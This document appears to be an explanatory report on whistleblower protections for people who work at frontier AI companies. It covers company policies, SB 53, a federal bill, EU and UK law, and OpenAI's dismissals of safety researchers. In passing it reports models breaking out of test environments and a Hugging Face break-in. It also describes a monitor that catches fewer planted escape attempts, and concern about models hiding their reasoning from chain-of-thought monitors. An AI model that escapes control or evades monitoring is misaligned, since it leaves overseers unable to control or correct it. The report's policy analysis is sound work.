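Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers failures to follow its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It treats internal reports of such failures as legally protected, though AIWI wanted Anthropic to explain which law it meant. The policy is less helpful to an employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and anyone who objected could not easily call this a breach because the company had changed the rule.

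Google has no public whistleblowing policy for DeepMind, but its code of conduct explains how staff can raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta keeps its main policy internal. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, that it was developing a process for reports about catastrophic danger. Those reports would ultimately go to Meta's governance staff, its director of alignment and risk, and its chief AI officer, who also leads the work that many of the reports would be about.

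In July 2025 AIWI and its founder, Karl Koch, began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 former AI employees, academics and other signatories joined. OpenAI was then the only frontier developer that had published its policy, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. Anthropic published its own within months. AIWI reported that another AI company, which it has not named, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

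The campaigners argue that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish theirs. Competitors could probably do little with details such as a hotline number. A company may worry that people can more easily hold it to a published promise, but employees would see that as an advantage.

### What the gradings measure

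The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the latest independent grades of companies' whistleblowing policies. The institute scored each policy out of 10 on 29 points, such as whether people can report anonymously and whether investigators are independent. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

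| Company | Whistleblowing policy public? | Quality, late 2025 | Quality, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

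These scores measure what companies write about their whistleblowing systems, in public or in answers to the institute's survey. Google could therefore score higher than OpenAI with a policy that outsiders can't read. The institute gives no points where it finds no information, so Z.ai, which skipped the whistleblowing questions, may have a better system than its zero suggests.

Small differences between the leading companies' scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although the Integrity Line allows it, according to OpenAI's policy. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, level with Google's. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. OpenAI may have described one in its survey answers. AIWI supported the institute's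 research, so the campaign and the grading are not entirely independent.

Two other measures cover how much of the policy the public can read and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge that treatment, the institute looks at known cases, leaks, contracts that restrict criticism, and resignations over safety. Meta does much worse on its treatment of people than on its written policy. The institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

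Seven outside experts then graded the companies' overall governance, including their legal structure. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus. They used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's October dismissals, so the grades may already be too generous or too harsh.

### Use, outcomes and retaliation

All nine companies scored zero for tracking how well their reporting systems work. Without figures on how reports are handled, outsiders can't tell whether a well-written policy works in practice. Anyone comparing policies would rate two companies with the same policy equally, even if one received 40 reports in a year, acted on 15 of them, and lost one of the people who reported, while the other received two reports, acted on neither, and lost both people.

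A low number of reports could mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline, so the number is hard to interpret by itself. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A high number of reports therefore doesn't prove that a company is behaving badly, though the study found only a correlation, and well-run companies may simply attract more reports.

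AIWI therefore wants companies to publish the outcomes of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, the share of people who leave after reporting a concern, and whether staff know about and trust the system. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70 per cent agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Publishing such figures is fairly common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A small AI company might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying the people involved.

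Current and former employees have told AIWI that many of their colleagues don't know about or understand their company's system for raising concerns. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another said managers were automatically notified when someone took the whistleblowing training. People who talk to AIWI are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the companies could show this by publishing their own surveys.

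### How much to reveal

The Right to Warn signatories argued that the public needs to know more, because companies had only weak obligations to share risk information with governments and none to share it with the public. Details also make a warning easier to check, since a regulator or reporter could start from facts such as the date of a shortened test and the name of the executive who approved a launch.

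Some people who work on safety disagreed with the letter. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public later. This could exclude colleagues who had never leaked anything, and safety teams could learn about launches too late to prevent much.

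But staff also lose trust when a company ignores them, and an invitation to a meeting is of little use if they can't change the decision. The practical disagreement is mostly about when the company has had enough opportunity to act. OpenAI summarises the European rules on this in an appendix for staff there. The law may protect a public disclosure if nobody took appropriate action within a set time after a report, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the person reasonably believes that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. With a deadline, the employee doesn't have to guess whether a slow response is a refusal, although people can still disagree about whether the action was appropriate.

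Insiders can often raise a concern without disclosing the dangerous details. For example, William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony gave senators enough information to question OpenAI about the weaknesses, but he did not explain how to exploit them, so it was of little use to a thief.

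In the example of the shortened test, the public could learn that the company planned three weeks of testing, stopped after one and launched anyway. The questions that made the model give dangerous answers should go only to people who need them to check the claim, such as specialists at a government testing body. Trade secrets are harder to separate from the safety concern, because a new training method might be both useful to a rival and the reason the model is dangerous. An insider could then publicly describe what the model does and leave the method for a confidential report.

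If an insider makes a vague public allegation, the company can call it misleading and keep the missing details secret. Insiders can reduce this problem by giving the full evidence to a regulator first, then telling the public they have done so. That works only if the regulator is willing and able to examine the evidence.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

American airline crews have been able to report safety concerns confidentially outside their companies since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

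The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which knows a lot about aviation and can't punish pilots, took over the reports the following year. Its analysts can call whoever filed a report to ask for details, then remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database. They also alert people who can fix any hazard it describes.

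The FAA generally can't use pilots' reports against them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. People have submitted more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed anyone's identity. The system works because pilots trust the body that receives the reports, benefit from reporting, and can see the results.

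A similar system for AI could have helped with the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and June 2026. Engineers could have reported models breaking out of test environments, and an outside analyst might have noticed the pattern and warned other developers. But pilots mostly report errors and hazards in routine flying, whereas many AI insiders want to challenge a decision by their own executives. There are also so few frontier developers that removing a name from a report about an unusual experiment might not hide who wrote it or which company it came from.

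The aviation reporting system also relies on others to act on its reports. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an American captain reported that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA could circulate the complaint, but only the FAA could ground the aircraft in the United States, and it did not do so until after the second crash.

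## Which disclosures does the law protect?

An American employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Many laws forbid dismissing whistleblowers, but most protect only people who report illegal conduct. Training a model that nobody fully understands is generally legal, so a researcher who warns about such a model may have no protection.

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time, with separate laws for fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, but it has not passed one for AI. The Whistleblower Protection Act, however, protects most federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. A scientist at the government's AI testing centre therefore has federal protection that a researcher at OpenAI lacks.

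*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says this gap was part of the reason for the Right to Warn letter, whose signatories feared harms that were not yet illegal.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking by their employer. It too fails to cover reports of dangers that break no law, as LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for dangerous behaviour.

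Legislators can fill the gap by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. They can also make companies' safety promises legally binding, so that an employee who reports a broken promise is reporting a violation of the law. California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. That month, LawAI identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Other companies may have passed it without publishing how much computing they used.

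The bill that the California Legislature passed requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee covered by California law who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these duties can report it and be protected by the general whistleblower law. For example, if a company commits in its framework to three weeks of testing for biological-weapons risks but stops after one, a researcher there can now report that as a violation.

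SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from "covered employees", whom the statute's text on FindLaw defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team, so courts may have to decide.

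A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

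LawAI notes that these conditions exclude a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large, and deaths that occur separately rather than in one incident. The law does not specify how likely the disaster must be. A researcher who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths, which is 100 deaths on average, might have no way to know whether a judge would call that risk "material".

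It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who disclosed the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June 2026. Models were breaking out of their test environments, which sounds like evading their developer's control. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. A safety researcher could have argued that the same behaviour in a stronger model might do that much harm, but would have risked losing their job if a court disagreed.

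Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI thinks "federal authority" could include many agencies but perhaps not members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to the press or the public, even when the danger is imminent.

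Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Under the section on retaliation, the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is harder to show. Someone who makes an honest but poorly supported report could therefore lose their job if the company identifies them. LawAI warns that companies could often identify the person reporting, especially if only a small safety team may use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

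An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees. A judge can order the company to keep the employee in their job while the case continues, and must consider whether letting the punishment stand would deter colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argued that SB 53 lacks a proper set of remedies and a time limit for suing. LawAI is less worried about remedies because it thinks those in the rest of the Labor Code apply.

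The state itself can fine an employer that retaliates no more than $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A developer that breaks its safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

A report that reaches the attorney general safely may still not lead to anything. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The office can pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but journalists cannot obtain them through public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary, which should give outsiders their first evidence of how often employees use the law.

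### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newspaper, traced the narrower definition of who is protected to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. A California Legislature analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from the definition.

The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower scope threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict damage on the scale the law requires. She overstated the difficulty, since an employee needs only a reasonable belief. Such a belief is still hard to document when the disaster would be unprecedented.

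Under the statute, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, contrary to the Public Press's report that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but the definition of these incidents determines which employees the law covers and what companies must report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He also took the developers' worries about trade secrets seriously.

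SB 53 protects employees only when they report to officials or to someone inside the company, and the state keeps the reports confidential. The concern about trade secrets would be stronger if the law also protected disclosures to newspapers. A broader law would probably produce more mistaken reports, which take time to investigate. But SB 53 leaves out contractors, including some whom companies hire specifically to find dangers.

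SB 53 protects reports about practices that may not break any law, which its author, Senator Scott Wiener, called a bold new step. This protection was new for AI, but the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and California's healthcare law, had protected such reports for years.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. Its definition of an employer extends beyond AI developers, so it could also protect a nurse who reports that a hospital's AI system violates federal law.

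The bill would protect someone who reasonably believes they are reporting any of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

William Saunders' testimony about OpenAI's security weaknesses would probably have fallen under the last of these, since the bill covers former employees and reports to Congress. It also covers reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

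Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any token response. This is partly overstated, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the wording might also exclude an employee's first warning to a manager, because the company may not yet have had a chance to respond badly.

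An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal court and jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill allows up to six years to sue in some cases, but the employee must complain to the department first. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline, which people who wait could miss.

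Under the bill, employees could not sign these rights away. A confidentiality agreement could not block a protected report, and an employer could not use an arbitration clause to keep a retaliation claim out of court. This ban on waivers would have only partly covered OpenAI's old exit agreements. The bill would have protected a former employee who went to Congress, but not one who criticized the company publicly, which is the freedom Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep.

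The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, rather than Grassley's own. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

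Whistleblower protection might also pass as part of a larger law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported on a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would protect whistleblowers and preempt state laws on model development for three years. Depending on its final wording, such a law could suspend SB 53's duties on developers. California employees would then have fewer violations to report, even if the state's ban on retaliation remained in force.

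### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower clause. The state relies instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, a general whistleblower law that protects people who report a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York therefore has less need for a special clause than California did.

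Section 740 sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step in some situations, such as when they reasonably believe the danger is imminent and serious. Employees can also use section 740 to report a company's breach of any duty that RAISE adds.

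Illinois has a frontier AI law too, SB 315, but employees there can also use the state's older and broader Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, that act has protected employees who report their employer's conduct to a supervisor or a public body if they believe in good faith that it poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. A researcher in Chicago may therefore be better protected when reporting a legal but dangerous practice than most of her colleagues at the company's San Francisco headquarters.

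### The European Union and Britain

The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants, as well as relatives who work in the same field and could face retaliation for the disclosure. LawAI contrasts this with SB 53, which does not cover spouses, although both partners in many San Francisco area couples work in AI.

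The EU whistleblower directive also ties protection to lawbreaking, specifically breaches of EU law. It covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have occurred or are very likely to occur. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so conduct that is legal in California may breach EU law.

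The European AI Office, which oversees those developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report and to answer officials' questions anonymously. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can submit evidence. Whether their employer may punish them for it depends mostly on the law where they work, so the tool gives a researcher in San Francisco much less protection than one in Paris.

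Britain has no AI-specific whistleblower law. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, protects workers who report that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if nobody has broken a law. They must reasonably believe that this is true and that the disclosure is in the public interest. Many contractors count as workers, and an employer cannot enforce a contract term that forbids a protected disclosure. These rules matter for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

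The word "likely" could still exclude some disclosures. In a 2003 case about another part of the same definition, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe might fail that test. She could argue that a company already endangers people by exposing them to that chance.

British law also protects some disclosures to the press. The worker must meet strict conditions, such as having already told the employer or fearing punishment for doing so, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. To decide whether it was reasonable, tribunals consider who received the information, how serious the danger was and what the employer did about any earlier warning.

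### One researcher under each law

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer studies the software that monitors a model for attempts to escape control. In January the software caught 95 of 100 planted attempts, and now it catches 60. The company's safety framework sets no minimum detection rate, so the drop breaks no law. She tells her manager, who keeps the model running. She then sends her results to an outside evaluator without permission, and finally gives them to a newspaper. The table shows which of these disclosures each law would protect if she worked under it.

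| Law | Telling her manager | Telling the evaluator | Telling the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US federal law | No general protection | No | No |
| California's general law | No, because no law is broken | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold | No | No |
| Federal AI bill (not yet law) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger | No | No |
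| New York's general law (RAISE has no clause) | Yes, if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |
| Illinois' Whistleblower Act | Yes, on a good-faith belief in such a danger | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | No, unless the company uses the evaluator as a reporting channel | Only if she suspects a breach and meets the conditions for going public |
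| UK law | Yes, if she reasonably believes that people's safety is likely to be endangered | Possibly, under the conditions for wider disclosure | Possibly, under the same conditions |

American law would treat an employee who sent test results to an expert evaluator much like one who sent them to a newspaper, even if the evaluator already had access to the model and had promised to keep the company's secrets. The employee would be safer sending the results to a government testing body, which would probably count as a federal authority under SB 53. If talking to the evaluator was part of her job, she might not need a whistleblower law, but the company could dispute that, as OpenAI did with the researchers it fired in October 2026.

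Under SB 53, the company still could not punish her for warning her manager, even after her later disclosures. But it could fire her for going to the newspaper, and if it fired her for any reason, it would certainly claim that this was why.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, and they often have another explanation. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, though it looks suspicious.

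SB 53 and the federal bill use the same two-step test to decide whether a company punished an employee for her report. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though it need not be the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

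In the example, the researcher might find an email in which her manager called her warning disloyal. That could be enough for the first step. The company might then produce a rule against leaking to the press and records of five other people it had fired for breaking that rule, in which case the company would probably win. If it had only reprimanded two earlier leakers, it would have much more trouble winning.

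The Supreme Court considered a similar test in 2024 in the case of Trevor Murray, an analyst dismissed by the bank UBS. Murray said that colleagues had pressed him to skew his research. The court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate, only that his complaint had contributed to his dismissal. A year later an appeals court threw out the jury verdict in his favour for the second time, because the trial judge had defined "contributing" too loosely. UBS had fired him in 2012, so a whistleblower can spend more than a decade in court even under a favourable test.

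Under European law, a person only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work. Courts must then presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. In Britain, an employer that demotes or sidelines a worker must explain its reasons. But if it dismisses someone with less than two years' service, the employee has to prove that the disclosure was the main reason. New York's section 740 has no rule like California's for shifting the burden of proof, so the employee usually has to show that the company's explanation is false.

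Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The employer could still rebut the presumption, for instance with poor performance reviews from before the report. California's labour law has included a similar presumption since 2024, but SB 53's section on retaliation does not include one.

One objection is that an employee who expects to be fired could file a report to make dismissal harder, though the requirement for a reasonable belief should stop the worst abuses. A fixed deadline also gives employers a reason to wait, because the presumption would not apply if a company fired someone on day 91.

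### Proposed reforms

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect staff at outside evaluators. Some evaluators test models under partnerships rather than paid contracts, so a researcher who sees a developer misreport a result may be neither its employee nor its contractor. The proposal would cover anyone the developer had given access to a private system under a written agreement. Congress has widened definitions of who is protected before, after officials read a corporate fraud law so narrowly that they rejected many claims from employees of subsidiaries.

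This reform would have limited effect if developers could still choose their evaluators, because a developer could decline to renew an agreement without punishing any individual researcher.

Including equity in back pay could matter more to employees than any other change. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity. If an engineer earning the median lost a year's pay to retaliation, double back pay would be about $557,000 counting only cash, or about $1.1 million counting equity too. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity, and in one recent case a court held that stock options were not wages.

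Foreign employees have another reason to stay silent. Someone on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, typically has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The proposal would let whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. It would first require a "credible showing" of retaliation, which could limit weak complaints.

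Gitau and colleagues also propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be $50 million instead of California's $10,000. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if the whistleblower had reported a substantial danger to the public. Most AI safety cases would involve such a danger, so the longer sentence could apply often. Managers might then hesitate to discipline an employee for poor work, although prosecutors would have to prove intent to retaliate.

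The same proposal would protect people who go public when other channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. Federal employees already have some protection for direct public disclosure, although Gitau and colleagues describe such disclosure as unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights.

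Developers could fairly object that the proposal excludes classified information but not other dangerous technical details. A law could protect a researcher who publicly reveals that monitoring has failed without protecting one who publishes instructions for evading it.

Karl Koch of AIWI, who helped write the proposals, also co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz and a commentary on SB 53. Much of the detailed criticism of American AI whistleblower law therefore comes from a small group of advocates. Their suggestions mostly copy existing rules from other industries or countries, which makes them easier to judge than entirely new ones.

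### Rewards

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays whistleblowers. Some people want a scheme for AI like the SEC's, which gives whistleblowers a share of the money the agency collects. A reward could compensate a researcher who may never work at a frontier developer again, and could persuade someone to report who would otherwise stay silent to protect their equity.

Rewards based on current penalties would be small. At the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, the reward from SB 53's maximum fine would be $300,000, less than seven months' median pay for an Anthropic engineer. If the fine were 1 per cent of revenue, the reward in a case against a company with $5 billion in revenue could be up to $15 million.

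Rewards based on fines also don't help people who report dangers that break no law, because there is no fine to share. A government could pay them from a separate fund, but officials would have to decide how much a warning was worth when the disaster had not happened, perhaps because the warning had prevented it.

Critics of rewards worry that employees will wait for a violation to grow before they report it, or will go straight to the government, although most recipients of SEC awards had gone to their employers first. Money can also attract weak claims. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, and two people sent more than half of them. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff could struggle with far fewer. A company would also find it easier to dismiss a critic who stood to make millions.

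Whistleblower rewards are best suited to cases where the law is clear and the fines are large. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed using fines on smugglers of advanced AI chips to pay people who report the smuggling. Officials can check whether chips reached a banned buyer much more easily than they can check whether a model's monitoring has become unreliable.

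## How do AI companies respond to insider critics?

If the law doesn't protect a critic, the employer largely decides what happens next. AI companies have given critics what they asked for, argued with them in public, reorganised their teams, fired them and sent legal demands to their allies. A company may do several of these at once. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI fired three safety researchers and, about a week later, agreed with the recommendations in their parting letter.

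### Concession and rebuttal

Companies have usually made concessions after a criticism became public. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after Vox exposed them. On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

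Anthropic has since turned its own promise into fairly detailed rules that employees can look up. It will give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, with a large exception for certain categories, such as the designs of its models, which the company thinks are likely to leak.

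Companies also argue back. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener about SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They said that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, which was that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, partly for national security reasons. Congress had passed no such law, so OpenAI could sincerely believe this and still benefit from the delay in regulation. Readers could judge the dispute for themselves by comparing the bill with OpenAI's published letter about it.

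Executives sometimes carry on despite warnings from their employees. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is right, managers overruled staff who had seen the danger coming.

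OpenAI said in late October that it had run its new monitoring software on a replay of the break-in, and that the software raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, but it may not show how well the software would detect a different break-in, because engineers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it needs to catch.

### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

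OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams its critics worked in. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024, Transformer looked up the people credited on a December 2023 announcement of the team's research grants. Of the ten who were not administrative or communications staff, only three were still at OpenAI. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left.

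OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks such as helping with biological weapons, has had several leaders. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first leader, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the company did not publicly announce the move, and days later US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the team day to day. Candela had stepped down by April 2025, and in December Altman advertised for a new head. OpenAI has denied that it disbanded the team.

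OpenAI broke up Miles Brundage's AGI readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it also disbanded the small Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's stated mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

A reorganisation can help or harm safety work. Suppose a company moves 20 safety researchers from one team into ten product groups, two in each. They will hear about launches earlier and may catch more problems. But each pair now reports to a manager who wants to ship, and nobody has the job of comparing the ten products. Outsiders would need more than a team's name or closure to tell which effect was larger at OpenAI. They would need to know how much computing power the researchers received before and after the changes, and how often they managed to delay a launch.

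### The investigation that led to the October 2026 dismissals

The three researchers whom OpenAI fired around 1 October 2026 had worked on some of its most sensitive safety problems. They described their roles a week later in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, worked on alignment tests and also took part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, co-led work at OpenAI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

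Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that popularised the term.

All three wanted to protect the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. A person or another program can read those steps for signs of bad behaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable, but harder to monitor. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way, and Wang was a co-author.

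In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of the reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

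Greenblatt was also helping METR analyse the logs of the Hugging Face break-in as a contractor. Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not see its intellectual property.

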